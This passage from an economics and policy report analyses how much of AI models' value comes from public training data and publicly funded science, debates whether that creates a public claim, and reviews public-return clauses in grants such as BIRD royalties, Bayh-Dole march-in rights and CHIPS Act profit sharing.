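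There is less evidence on b. *The Economics of AI Training Data* (2025) lists estimating data's contribution to production among four open problems in the field. The most useful experiment is in *Introducing talkie* by Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026). They trained a model with 13 billion weights on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, which is out of copyright in the United States. They also trained a second model, with the same design and the same amount of computing, on modern web pages.

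The two models did about equally well on basic language and number tests. The old-text model did worse on knowledge, and removing questions that nobody could have answered in 1930 closed only about half the gap. On programming, smaller pairs of models showed a very large gap, with the old-text models solving only one-line problems or making small changes to examples they were given. Some of the shortfall comes from bad scanning rather than the age of the text, since models learned only 30 per cent as efficiently from ordinary machine transcriptions as from human ones.

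Levine and colleagues think they can collect more than a trillion tokens of historical text, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT of late 2022. If developers confined to old text stayed four years behind for good, the formula for delays would give a b of 0.82. If they never got past the original ChatGPT's level, b would be lower and would keep falling as the frontier advanced. Old books are also free public data, so a developer with no free text would do even worse. That makes 0.82 a rough ceiling on b, unless the developer could buy good replacements cheaply.

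If we accept that ceiling and the narrower range for a, the range for the public share shrinks from 9–52 per cent to about 18–48. The upper end barely moves because no experiment sets a floor for b. Removing only openly licensed text, or only copyrighted text, still leaves the developer with the other kind.

### Decompositions of AI progress

Some researchers have already divided AI progress among computing, algorithms and data, the three inputs that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) names as its drivers. Their shares look like ready-made answers. The best-known come from Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, and they use the Shapley value too. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, fitted a formula for prediction error to about 230 language models:

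L = A / (N e^(gt))^α + B / (D e^(ht))^β

N is the number of weights, D is the number of training tokens and t is the time in years. The rates at which better methods make weights and tokens more efficient are g and h, respectively, and the researchers fit the remaining constants to the data. To compare two models, they treat the changes in N, D and the two kinds of efficiency as the players. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) had used much the same method for image classifiers.

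*Pretraining progress is mostly data*, a newer experiment published on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website in 2026, trained new models instead of comparing old ones. It combined one open model recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025. The results show how much less computing the 2025 versions needed to match the 2019 ones.

| Work | Comparison | Data | Everything else |
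|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Image models, ResNet50 to ViT-e | 25% (more images) | 41% computing, 34% algorithms |
| Ho and colleagues | Language models, a 2018 transformer to GPT-3 | 36% (more text) | 57% larger models, 7% efficiency |
| *Pretraining progress is mostly data* | Small language models, 2019 to 2025 | 12.0 times less computing (better text) | 3.7 times less computing (better recipes) |

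These figures divide the improvement between two models, and the earlier model already used public inputs, so none of them is a value for b. The 2019 text in the newest experiment was a set of web pages that Reddit users had linked to, so the 12-fold gain measures six years of better collecting and filtering. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts growth in training compute for the largest models at about fivefold a year. At that pace, compute grows 12-fold in about a year and a half, and the delay formula gives a b of 0.93 for a delay of that length. This b reflects only the loss from going back to 2019's web text, and the loss from having no web text would be larger.

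The headline shares also count extra training text as compute. Training compute is roughly six times the number of weights times the number of tokens, so training on more text uses more compute. Ho and colleagues attribute 60 to 95 per cent of the improvement to scaling up compute and 5 to 40 per cent to algorithms. In the comparison with GPT-3, more than a third of the total improvement came from extra text. They also note that their method cannot distinguish better text from better use of the same text.

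The categories also don't follow the line between public and private. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) estimates that better algorithms made training 3,360 times as efficient as with LSTMs, an older kind of network, at 2023 levels of computing. The transformer and a better balance between model size and amount of text account for 88 per cent of that gain on a logarithmic scale. Google and its sister company DeepMind developed and published both advances, so whether they count as public depends on whether the word means publicly funded or openly published.

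The gain from the transformer also grew with the amount of computing, from about 8-fold to 29-fold within the small experiments. Gundlach and colleagues had to extrapolate a long way to reach 2023 levels of computing, but if the pattern holds, a free idea produces most of its value on expensive private chips. The experiment cannot divide that value between the idea and the chips, so an estimate needs a rule for doing so.

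More recent estimates are vaguer about the split. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026) puts software progress, which includes both algorithms and data, at around tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent range of twofold to fiftyfold. It suggests that better data probably account for most of the gain. There is too little public data on post-training to establish a reliable trend, so the estimates mostly describe pretraining. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) leaves out distilled models, which learn from a larger model's output, because their training compute doesn't include the compute used to train the larger model.

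Decompositions are more useful for testing how inputs combine. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* found that the separate effects of recipe and text, added together, explained 88 per cent of the variation in test scores. If monetary value followed the same pattern, losses from missing science and missing data would add up, and the middle case would be 31 per cent instead of 28. But test scores are a loose guide to monetary value, and the models tested were tiny by current standards.

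### Counting the same thing twice

Separate measurements nearly always overlap. Gundlach and colleagues measured the saving from each of several improvements and multiplied the results to get 21.7-fold, but when they made all the changes together, the saving was 7.9-fold. Multiplying the separate savings from the 2025 text and the 2025 recipes gives 44-fold, but the yearly rate for the two together implies about 15-fold. In the invented middle case, the separate losses of 40 and 22 add up to 62, which is more than the joint loss of 53.

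Some double counting is harder to see because the same work contributes in two ways. A grant-funded paper can give engineers a method and also be part of the training text. An analyst can avoid counting it twice by including the method in a and the text in b. Suppose that 5 of the 40 points lost by removing the public data came from research papers, and the analyst's delay for science already included the loss of those papers. Then b should be 0.65, and the public share falls from 28 to 26 per cent. Public chip research could also be counted twice, because the price of chips already includes it.

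A decomposition can also credit better algorithms with gains that came from training data. According to Epoch AI, DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97 per cent of a larger model's abilities with 3 per cent of the computing. Much of that gain came from what the larger model had already learned from its text.

### Questions to ask of a published figure

Anyone who meets an estimate of the public share can test it with these questions.

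- What value does the percentage apply to? In the invented example, 28 per cent of $20 billion in rent is $5.6 billion a year. Applied to $100 billion of revenue it would be $28 billion, most of which the company owes to suppliers and staff. A share of market value is a single sum and cannot be compared with either.
- What would have happened without the input? A claim that AI could not exist without the web sets b at zero, which with the middle case's science gives a public share of 54 per cent. Look for a number of years, a cost of substitutes or an experiment behind the claim, and check whether "without" means that the text never existed or that it cost money.
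- Who are the players? Treating data and science as a single public player lowers the high case from 52 to 45 per cent. Splitting the company into a laboratory and an equally indispensable chip supplier lowers the middle case from 28 to 19.
- Has anything been counted twice? Apply the same method to chips, engineers and capital. If the shares then come to more than 100 per cent, the figure is a marginal contribution and not a share. Check for science inside the price of chips or the text, text inside "compute", and subsidies inside profit.
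- Whose public is it? If American grants alone had brought the models forward by two years, and all governments' grants together by five, the science share would be 4 per cent for American taxpayers and nearly 10 per cent for taxpayers everywhere. Text has no national taxpayer behind it, and its writers live all over the world.
- What date does it describe? Erdil and Besiroglu credit data with 15 per cent of the improvement that led to the image model ViT-e if the starting point is AlexNet, from 2012, and with 25 per cent if it is the later ResNet50. Dollar figures for a fast-growing company go out of date even sooner.

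## Whether a contribution gives the public a claim

Suppose the middle case in the previous section were exactly right, and public data and science accounted for 28 per cent of the value of a company's models. The company could accept that figure and still refuse to pay anyone. To get from the figure to a payment, an advocate needs four premises:

1. The models' value depends on inputs that the public made or paid for.
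2. People whose inputs create value deserve a share of it.
3. They have not already received that share.
4. The state may collect it for them.

Politicians usually treat the public's contribution to AI and its claim to a share of the wealth as one question. Sanders's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, introduced in the U.S. Senate, opens with findings that the public should share in the wealth a public resource generates and that AI is such a resource. The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act Bill Summary* quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on the models' debt to the "collective experience, knowledge, [and] learnings of humanity". His remark supports only the premise about where the value comes from, which a company can accept without agreeing to share any of it.

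### How much of anyone's income is inherited

The claim that society creates most wealth is much older than AI. Herbert Simon, an economist who helped found AI research, compared incomes in rich and poor countries in an essay on basic income for Boston Review. He thought laziness explained little of the gap and attributed most of it to social capital, meaning stored knowledge, organisational and governmental skill, and privileged connections. He concluded that social capital produces at least about 90 per cent of income in countries like the United States.

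Alperovitz and Daly (2008), in *Unjust Deserts*, use historical evidence to reach the same figure. In their summary of the book, *The Undeserving Rich* (Dollars & Sense), they put American output per hour of work at about 15 times its 1870 level, although people today probably work with no more commitment or intelligence than people did then. They also cite the economist William Baumol, who calculated that innovation since 1870 contributes nearly 90 per cent of current output.

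These figures are marginal contributions, so they overstate the share. If an hour's work produces 15 units with today's knowledge and 1 with the knowledge of 1870, losing the new knowledge would remove 14 of the 15 units, or 93 per cent. Losing the workers would remove all 15. Under the Shapley rule, with new knowledge and labour as the players, knowledge gets 7 and labour gets 8. The same rule cuts Simon's 90 per cent to 45. That is still a very large share, but some of the knowledge came from companies already rewarded through patents and profits.

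Alperovitz and Daly also point out that inventors often reach the same result at about the same time. Elisha Gray and Antonio Meucci developed the telephone at the same time as Alexander Graham Bell, or earlier. This weakens Bell's claim to the whole reward, and also the claim for any one public grant, since someone else might soon have made the same discovery without it.

*AI and The Enclosure of the Scientific Commons* (Williams, 2026) argues that training materials account for most of the value of AI models, because writing them again would cost more than everything else. But this replacement cost is only an upper limit on what a buyer would pay. The ranges in the previous section are a better guide, and even at their low end the public's contribution is real.

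### From contribution to debt

Thomas Paine made the classic argument that such a contribution creates a debt in *Agrarian Justice* (1797). He reasoned that nobody made the earth, so in its natural state it belonged to everyone. Cultivation made land ten times more valuable, but the improvement couldn't be separated from the soil, so cultivators ended up owning both. Paine thought they had a right to the improvement but owed the community a "ground-rent" for the land. He proposed to collect it by taking a tenth of every estate at death, and more when the heirs were distant relatives or strangers. Everyone, rich or poor, would get £15 at 21 and £10 a year from 50, which he called a right and not charity.

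Paine's rule for land pays the community only for what the land was worth before anyone improved it, which is a tenth of its value once cultivated. The Shapley rule would credit the land with 5.5 parts in 10, because the cultivators could have produced nothing without it. Applied to AI, Paine's rule would pay the public for what its text would earn if there were no chips or engineers to train a model on it, which is almost nothing. His argument about other kinds of property goes further. A person alone on an island could never get rich, so he argued that any wealth beyond what people make with their own hands comes from living in society, and that they owe part of it back. He proposed the same charge of a tenth on this wealth but did not calculate how much society had contributed to it.

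Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, base the debt on reciprocity. They describe science as a practice that many generations have sustained, partly through the norm that people who use shared knowledge should add to it. In their view, a company that builds on published research has joined this practice and should contribute fairly, by publishing its own findings or, where publication would be dangerous, by providing useful tools and services. They add that living contributors, from teachers to miners, should not be left with too little either.

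Robert Nozick rejected this kind of reasoning in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He imagines neighbours who set up a public address system and assign each resident one day a year to entertain the rest. He argues that you don't have to take your turn, even if you have enjoyed the broadcasts, because other people can't put you under an obligation by starting a programme. Nor can someone throw books into your house and then demand payment. He concludes that inherited language and institutions do not create "a general floating debt" for the current society to collect. He thinks the demand is even weaker when the benefit cost the giver nothing, or when the person demanding payment is not the giver. Both conditions hold for much of AI's training text, because one more crawl costs a writer almost nothing and the treasury that would collect the money wrote very little of the text.

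Gabriel and Kasirzadeh answer that people in Nozick's examples receive benefits passively, whereas AI companies send out crawlers to collect text on an industrial scale and then sell what they build from it. The difference is real, but deliberate use doesn't create a debt by itself. Someone who deliberately takes a book from a box marked "free" owes nothing. The reply is therefore stronger for writers who set a price or a condition than for inputs that people made open to everyone.

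Training a model on a text leaves it available to others, unlike fencing off a field. Paine proposed the payments as compensation for landless people's loss of access to the soil. Williams, who compares AI to the enclosure of English common land, accepts that training leaves existing text untouched. He argues that AI instead damages the commons because machine-written submissions overwhelm the volunteers and scholars who check contributions. Wikipedia now prohibits nearly all contributions written with language models. This harm could justify compensation, but the amount would depend on the burden of checking submissions, so a company would owe the editors just as much even if it had paid for all its training data.

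Another problem is that the argument seems to apply far beyond AI. A bakery depends on public roads, arithmetic and thousands of years of experience with yeast, so if using common knowledge creates a debt, the baker has one too. Simon accepted this, and thought the moral argument could justify a flat income tax of 90 per cent on everybody. He suggested that 70 per cent would pay for all US government programmes plus about $8,000 a year for each inhabitant, and would still leave people with three times what, by his rough guess, they had earned through their own efforts.

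Charging AI companies but not bakers requires another reason. One is scale, since few industries use so much of other people's writing as a direct input. A better reason is that bakers all have access to the same recipes, so competition passes most of the benefit to their customers, while a company with few rivals can keep it. But this reason depends on who keeps the gain and has little to do with who created the input.

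Nozick's objection also applies more widely than many people who use it would like. The libertarian Mises Institute's *Nozick on Our Debt to Society* treats the passage as refuting a main justification for the welfare state. Someone who accepts ordinary taxes for schools and hospitals must believe either that people can owe money for benefits they never requested, or that a tax doesn't require a debt.

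### Whether the public has been paid, and who may collect

Williams estimates that the people who built the commons are getting back low billions of dollars, mostly from Anthropic's settlement with authors, while AI companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic hope for trillions. This comparison leaves out the gains to users. By the survey estimate given earlier, Americans' gains alone exceed the two companies' worldwide revenue. Governments also publish research so that others will use it, and when companies do, the funders get at least part of what they paid for.

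However, a farmer who shops at the supermarket she supplies still expects payment for her vegetables, even if its prices are low. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh accept that companies repay society through salaries, taxes and purchases, but doubt that the money reaches contributors widely or fairly, though they do not measure the shortfall. Judging by the available figures, the American public as a whole has probably already received more than its share, while someone like the retired nurse on the health forum has received almost nothing.

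Only a government could realistically collect for individual writers, because a payment scheme they ran themselves would cost more than most of them received. Paine had a different reason for making society "the treasurer", which was that workers would not save the extra from higher daily wages for old age. Nozick argued, however, that having an obligation doesn't mean others may force you to meet it. For example, you might refuse to make a promise until the other person promises never to force you to keep it. You would then owe what you promised, but the other person would have no right to force you to keep it. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh note that, on this view, fairness could require a company to contribute even if it would be wrong to compel it. Their argument may therefore show that companies ought to share without showing that a government may make them. But the law doesn't always require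 consent, since courts already order people to return money they received by mistake.

Another difficulty is that many contributors are dead. If their claims passed to their descendants, a government would have no right to collect for everyone. Simon saw no moral basis for an absolute right to inherit along family lines. If he is right, everyone now living has inherited those claims jointly.

### Four contributors

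How well the premises hold up depends on who is making the claim. A Wikipedia editor chose a licence that lets anyone reuse her articles, even commercially, if they credit the source and release adaptations on the same terms. Her work helped the models, but she gave up payment in advance, so demanding money would go back on her offer. Her conditions still count, though it is an open legal question whether a trained model is an adaptation. Williams is sure that many contributors will feel wronged even if courts side with the companies. The remedy closest to what the editor asked for would be a model that others can reuse, or help with maintaining the site.

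A novelist who refused permission has a stronger claim, because it rests on consent and hardly depends on the value of her contribution. Her book may have made no measurable difference to the model, but someone who takes your car without asking owes you something even if the trip was a waste of time. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) describes how creative work available online can be used in commercial training without the usual means by which creators control or charge for reuse. A public fund wouldn't help her much, because she would get the same dividend as her neighbours, and the fund would be collecting on text that is not public property. The estimate for public data in the previous section covered all the text that companies got free, including hers, so the analyst should subtract her part before calling the rest a public claim.

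Taxpayers who funded research grants had no choice about paying, but their government chose the terms. It usually let universities keep any patents and let everyone read the papers. Charging for that research now would change those terms after the fact, although the government could set different terms for future grants. Of the four cases, this is the only one in which the body collecting the money also represents the people who made the contribution.

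A writer in Kenya whose articles helped to train an American model has as good a claim as any American blogger. If she rarely uses AI, she has probably received less in return. But the US government does not represent her, and a US levy spent on Americans would give her nothing.

### Which public

The Kenyan case shows a gap in the usual political argument. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, published by Sanders's Senate office in June 2026, quotes him as saying that AI rests on "the collective knowledge of humanity". He then said that the American people must have the power to slow AI down and make sure it benefits humanity, but his bill would create an American fund.

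The difference has a large effect on the sums. The invented company in the previous section had $20 billion a year of rent, and the public share was 28 per cent, or about $5.6 billion. That is about $16 a year for each American, or 70 cents for each person in the world. If the US government collected only for American contributions, its share would be smaller. It would be about 13 per cent if Americans wrote half of the public text, another invented figure, and American grants alone brought the models forward by two years. If a levy took the full 28 per cent for Americans, more than half of the money would be for contributions that other people made.

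Earlier writers noticed the problem without solving it. Paine held that the earth belonged to the whole human race, but he planned a separate fund for each nation and offered £100 of his own money each to a French fund and an English one. Simon set aside justice between nations, although his 90 per cent estimate came from comparing them. He suggested that rich countries could help poor ones cheaply by exporting knowledge. For AI, that would mean sharing methods or models instead of money.

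Gabriel and Kasirzadeh argue that everyone in the world has a claim. They give two answers to the objection that fishers, farmers and young children did not all help to build AI. The first is that nobody can trace contributions person by person, so the practical course is to benefit everyone. The second is that the claim could rest on common ownership of the natural resources that technology uses, which is close to Paine's view. The first answer could give some people a share they didn't earn, and the second has little to do with text or science. Two of their other arguments, from human rights and from the unfairness of being born poor, do not depend on contribution and would direct most of the money to the poorest countries, regardless of who wrote the training data.

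Kenya could tax AI sales, but the revenue would depend on how much Kenyans spend on AI, so it would be small even if Kenyan writing had contributed a lot. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), which models the British economy, describes another obstacle for countries that import AI. Local firms would pay licence fees to foreign owners and deduct them from their taxable profits, so ordinary corporate tax would collect almost nothing from the rent. Only a levy on AI revenue, or a tax on the fees as they left the country, would capture it.

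### Taxing rent, whoever created it

A government could tax the rent without settling who earned it, since taxing part of it should not reduce the supply of any input. David Ricardo attributed differences in the value of farmland to fertility and location, and a tax on that advantage gives the owner no reason to farm less. The American reformer Henry George later applied similar reasoning to city land, which becomes more valuable as the population around it grows. In a review of *Unjust Deserts*, Batt (2008) complains that tax designers have since chosen to charge earned and unearned income at similar rates.

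George called this gain unearned because society had created it, which is again an argument from attribution, but the efficiency argument doesn't depend on who created the gain. Suppose a company has $100 billion of capital and an operating profit of $30 billion a year, and the government assumes that investors need a 10 per cent return. Rent is then $20 billion, and a 50 per cent tax on it raises $10 billion. Investors keep $20 billion, or 20 per cent of their capital. The tax would therefore deter investment only if investors needed a return of more than 20 per cent, twice what the government assumed.

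Retroactive taxes are harder to defend. People who bought Anthropic's shares at its listing paid for the rent they expected it to earn, so a surprise levy would fall on them and spare the early investors who had sold. Other investors would also plan for further surprise levies. Paine had the same worry about land. He did not blame the current owners, and he proposed collecting the tax at death so that nobody would have to give up property while alive.

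Faivre and Cen give three more reasons to tax AI that don't require attribution: correcting harms, spreading costs and gains more evenly, and paying for oversight. They suggest that legislation may be slow if it has to wait for agreement on whether training is fair use. A tax on rent avoids that wait but still needs a moral premise. Nozick objected to taking someone's money for a book they didn't request, even if the person "has nothing better to spend the money on", and a rent tax that discourages no activity is open to the same objection. Its supporters have to assume that a government may tax for public purposes, which most voters already accept.

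Competition affects the two arguments differently. If rivals drove AI prices down until no company earned any rent, a rent tax would raise nothing, but the argument for the tax would give no reason to object, because users would have the gain. Someone who believes that companies owe the public for its text could still want payment out of revenue, as writers and electricity suppliers do.

Attributing value to public contributions is mainly useful for questions that a rent tax leaves open. It gives a reason to charge AI companies before other businesses with high rents, much as a country charges oil companies for oil that it owns. It also bears on who should receive the money, including people abroad, and on which archives and research programmes are worth maintaining. Paine's distinction between a right and a charity also matters, because a government can drop a policy more easily than it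 can refuse to pay a debt.

Basing the public's claim on attribution limits the claim and invites a lot of argument about its size. If the low estimate is right, the public's share of $20 billion in rent is about $1.9 billion, and an advocate who has relied on attribution has no basis for asking for more. The high estimate would give $10.5 billion, so companies and governments would have a strong incentive to dispute how many years public science saved and how well a company could manage without free text. Companies would ask for credit for the licences they had bought and the free tools they had provided. Other governments could make the same claim on behalf of their own writers. Settling those claims would require knowing how much of the training data each country's people wrote, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic publishes that breakdown.

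## Writing terms that give the public a return

A government can ask for a return on future contributions without first settling what AI companies owe for past ones. Before giving a company a grant, a dataset or time on a public supercomputer, it can set a condition that the company may accept or refuse. Nozick's objection then loses its force, because a company that accepts has agreed to the obligation. Such a condition is a public-return clause, a term in a grant, subsidy, licence or contract that gives the public a share of later gains or access to the result.

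### What the clause has to settle

Suppose an agency gives a company $10 million to develop a product, and the company agrees to pay 3 per cent of the product's sales until it has paid back three times the grant. If sales are $500 million a year, the company pays $15 million a year, and payments stop after two years at $30 million. The figures are invented, but real clauses work in the same way:

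total paid = min(rate × sales so far, multiple × grant)

The cap has a large effect on the public's share of a successful product:

| Annual sales | Time to reach the cap | Paid over ten years | Share of ten years' sales | Paid over ten years with no cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 million | 50 years | $6 million | 3% | $6 million |
| $100 million | 10 years | $30 million | 3% | $30 million |
| $500 million | 2 years | $30 million | 0.6% | $150 million |
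| $5 billion | about 10 weeks | $30 million | 0.06% | $1.5 billion |

Companies want a cap so that their investors know the most the grant can cost them. The agency needs the cap to be high enough for successful projects to make up for those that fail. With a cap of three times the grant, the agency gets its money back, before interest, if a third of its grants reach the cap and the rest pay nothing. With a cap of one times the grant, it loses money unless every project repays its grant in full.

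The drafter also has to choose what the payment is based on. Sales are hard to hide, but a company owes a percentage of them even when it is losing money. Three per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 would have been $510 million, which would have nearly doubled its operating loss. A share of profit avoids this problem, but the contract then has to define profit, since Anthropic's accounts for that quarter show both a large net loss and an adjusted profit. Shares in the company need no such definition and their return has no cap, but they can lose value.

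A repayment contract's definition of the product matters as much as its rate. The Israel-United States Binational Industrial Research and Development Foundation, or BIRD, funds joint projects by companies in the two countries. According to its *BIRD Repayment Models* (2025), companies pay 5 per cent of gross sales with no time limit, and the amount they must repay rises from 100 per cent of the award after one year to 150 per cent from the fifth year. The contract defines the product by what it does rather than the technology inside it, and includes its derivatives, so a company can't end the payments by rebuilding the same product with new code. The foundation's *BIRD CPFA Milestone Template* (2025) also counts sales by affiliates, so a company can't avoid the payments by moving the product to a sister company.

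Israel's own grants have similar terms. The Israel Innovation Authority collects 3 to 5 per cent of annual revenue until the company has repaid the grant with interest. A company whose project never earns revenue owes nothing, so the grant works like a loan that the state forgives if the project fails. If the company sells the funded know-how abroad, the payment depends on the grant, the sale price and the company's research spending, up to six times the grant plus interest, or three times if the buyer keeps the research jobs in Israel for at least three years. The median payment by start-ups in such cases between 2005 and 2024 was less than 1.5 times. If a foreign laboratory paid $5 billion for a start-up with a $10 million grant, Israel could collect at most $60 million before interest, or 1.2 per cent of the price, so the clause does more to keep research in the country than to give the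 public a share of a large sale.

### Patents and prices

The United States has mostly asked for access instead of money. The Bayh-Dole Act lets universities and companies keep patents on federally funded inventions, but gives the funding agency "march-in rights" to require the patent's owner to license another company, and to grant the licence itself if the owner refuses. *Intellectual Property* (2026), a report by the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, lists the four grounds for using these rights: the owner is not bringing the invention into practical use, a health or safety need is unmet, the owner is not meeting federal rules on public use, or a licensee has broken the requirement to manufacture in the United States.

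No agency has used the power. Agencies have received about a dozen petitions to use it, most of them about the price of drugs or other medical technologies, and declined them all. One concerned Xtandi, a prostate cancer drug that could cost $178,000 a year without insurance and whose patents came from federally funded research at the University of California. The health department said that the drug was widely available and that the proceedings would take too long to lower the price much before the patents expired.

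In 2023 the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which writes the Bayh-Dole regulations, published draft guidance that would let agencies consider price. About 91 per cent of the nearly 52,000 comments supported it, but every university that commented opposed it, and by December 2025 the institute had no timetable for finishing it. Even an agency willing to act could affect few products. An academic study cited by GAO found that only 18 of 883 new drugs approved between 1985 and 2022 were covered solely by federally supported patents. For the others, a rival would still have needed permission to use the private patents.

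The original Act also automatically limited exclusive licences. A university could give a large company an exclusive licence for at most five years from the first sale or eight years from signing, whichever ended sooner, unless the agency agreed to more (Love, 2024, *Comments on NIH Proposal to Require License Holders to Provide Access Plans*). Congress removed the limit in 1984, just after a similar one in the licence for the cancer drug cisplatin had proved useful. When Bristol-Myers asked for seven more years of exclusivity, the government gave it five, in return for a 30 per cent price cut and $35 million for independent research. An expiry date makes the company come back and ask for more time, whereas under march-in rights the agency has to start a difficult proceeding to get anything.

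Governments can also invoke unused powers for other purposes. *The Bayh-Dole Tripwire* (Cummings, 2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick threatened to march in on Harvard's patents in August 2025, during the Trump administration's dispute with the university. The next month he told Axios that taxpayers should get half the benefit of patents from research they fund. GAO puts federal funding for basic and applied research at universities at about $42 billion in fiscal 2023. Even if universities earned a hypothetical $4 billion a year from licences, taking half would recover less than 5 per cent of that spending and give them less reason to patent and license anything.

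In 1989 the National Institutes of Health (NIH) began to put a "reasonable pricing" clause in its exclusive licences and its research agreements with companies. Two years earlier, the AIDS drug AZT, which government scientists had helped to develop, had gone on sale for $8,000 to $10,000 per patient a year. The clause required a reasonable relationship between a product's price, the public investment in it and the public's health needs. But the standard licence also said that no agency could "set or dictate prices", so it was unclear what the company had promised.

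Two drugs show how much the details of these terms mattered. For the AIDS drug ddI, the licence let the government license competitors if Bristol-Myers Squibb could not show that its price was reasonable, and the company charged less than the price of AZT. For the cancer drug Taxol, the National Cancer Institute asked the company to charge no more than the median price of 15 other cancer drugs. Those drugs had no public-return clause, so their median was simply the market price. The company complied, and charged $4.87 a milligram for a drug that the government had been making for 25 cents a milligram.

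NIH dropped the clause in 1995. Its director, Harold Varmus, said the clause had driven companies away from working with government scientists without a matching benefit to the public. The evidence was mainly testimony from companies and scientists, some of whom had trouble getting research materials even outside formal agreements. BioWorld reported in 1994 that the clause had put companies off even though NIH had never enforced it. Officials and industry representatives have since pointed to a jump in the number of agreements after 1995. Love, who campaigns for cheaper medicines, argues that this jump is misleading because the later totals include agreements for exchanging materials, a type that didn't exist until 1996.

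So the clause probably deterred some partners, but nobody has a good estimate of how many. Part of the trouble may have been the word "reasonable", since a company can budget for a 3 per cent royalty but not for an official's later opinion of its price. When NIH dropped the clause, it noted that its licensees routinely paid fees and royalties, and it continued to charge them.

### Profits and shares

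The CHIPS Act of 2022 gave the US Commerce Department $39 billion to support chip factories. CHIPS for America's *Protecting U.S. Taxpayers* (2023) announced that any company receiving more than $150 million in direct funding would have to share part of its returns if they exceeded its own projections by a set margin. The department called this "upside sharing".

GAO's *Semiconductors* (2025) found profit-sharing terms in 27 of the 40 projects with awards. The profit threshold at which sharing began ranged from about $3 million to $29.2 billion, with a median of $7.7 billion. The government's median share of profit above the threshold was 22 per cent. A project with the median threshold and median share that made a profit of $10 billion would pay the government 22 per cent of $2.3 billion, or about $506 million.

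The department did not expect to collect much, because it had set the thresholds well above projected profits. It wanted honest forecasts. A company that wants a large grant has a reason to predict low profits, but under upside sharing it would owe the government money if its profits far exceeded the forecast. The clause can therefore save public money by making the grant smaller, even if the company never pays anything, although nobody can observe how much larger the grant would have been without the clause. Checking profits for years takes staff and records, and the Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act* notes that House appropriators have stressed the duty to report to Congress on these agreements.

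In August 2025 the government took shares in Intel in place of upside sharing. Under the terms in Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025) of 22 August, a notice to investors, the government would pay $8.87 billion that it had already awarded to Intel or planned to pay it for secure military chips. Intel would issue up to 433.3 million shares in return, at an average of $20.47 each, and put the stake at 9.9 per cent. The shares closed that day at $24.80, according to CRN's *Intel’s US Equity Deal*, making the full stake worth about $10.7 billion, about $1.9 billion more than the government was paying.

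The Intel deal was better for taxpayers than a plain grant because it gave them an asset they could sell. It is less clear whether it was better than the contract it replaced. Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025) of 27 August reports that the government dropped the remaining project milestones, the workforce conditions beyond what the law requires and the right to a share of cash flow. Intel also received $5.7 billion at once instead of in stages as it built. These changes took away much of the public's power to make sure that the factories were built.

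The value of the government's stake in Intel has no cap, and each $10 change in the share price adds or removes about $4.3 billion. The stake brings little control, because the government must generally vote as Intel's board recommends. The government also has a warrant, a right to buy more shares at $20 each. It can use the warrant only within five years and only if Intel's ownership of its contract chipmaking business falls below 51 per cent, so the warrant mainly deters Intel from selling that business.

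Intel warned investors that a court or a later government might find the deal unauthorised, and that other governments might ask to turn their own grants into shares. US policy has not settled since. Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Opens New Funding Opportunity for Semiconductor R&D* (2025) advised applicants for chip research awards that the Commerce Department might expect equity or another share of the gains. Mayer Brown (2026) reported that a new funding notice for chip projects again allowed grants that gave the government no shares, as well as loans.

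### Should the state ask for a share?

The best-known case for these clauses comes from the economist Mariana Mazzucato, in *The Entrepreneurial State* (2013). She argues that governments act as investors as well as fixing markets, because they fund the early and uncertain stages of new technologies, including much of what went into the iPhone. Private investors cover their many losses with a few successes, but the state usually has no stake in the successes it funds. In 2009 the US government guaranteed a $535 million loan to the solar company Solyndra, which went bankrupt two years later. It also lent $465 million to Tesla, which repaid the loan with interest in 2013 while its share price rose sharply. Mazzucato proposes that the state keep shares, royalties or loans whose repayment depends on income, and use the money to fund the next round of investments.

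The usual reply is that the state already shares in every company's profits through tax. Suppose that the hypothetical product with $500 million of annual sales earns a 20 per cent profit. At the US federal rate of 21 per cent, the company pays $21 million a year in tax, which is more than the $15 million annual royalty and doesn't stop after two years. The royalty also reduces taxable profit, which lowers the tax by about $3 million a year, so the government's net gain from the royalty over the two years is $23.7 million instead of $30 million.

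Mazzucato replies that companies avoid a good deal of tax, partly by moving profits and patents abroad. Corporate tax also applies equally to a company that received a public grant and a rival that didn't, so it is a return on public goods in general, not on that grant. This matters most when the government chose one company over others. But governments can choose companies badly, and the hope of a large gain on their shares might lead them to favour projects that private investors would have funded anyway over fundamental research, which private investors neglect and which rarely produces shares to profit from.

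The more practical worry is that strict terms will deter companies, especially those with other sources of money. A start-up with no other funding will agree to pay 3 per cent of its sales. A company that can raise billions privately will turn down the grant, so a strict clause tends to leave the agency with the weaker applicants. That may be acceptable, since a company that refuses the grant probably didn't need the subsidy.

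### Terms for AI

Public computing time is easy to price. If a developer receives five million chip-hours that would have cost a hypothetical $2 each, it has received $10 million, and the clause at the start of this section could apply unchanged. If the developer grew as large as Anthropic, it would reach the $30 million cap in less than six days of sales. A government that wants to gain substantially from a rare success would need shares, a warrant or a much higher cap, and would have to accept that most of its stakes will be worth nothing.

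The model's successors are harder to cover. A company might train its first model on a public supercomputer, use it to generate training text for a second, and sell only the second. BIRD defines the product by its function, which would cover the second model, but a general-purpose model's function is so broad that the clause could cover everything the company ever sells. A cap or an end date keeps the company's obligation within reasonable limits.

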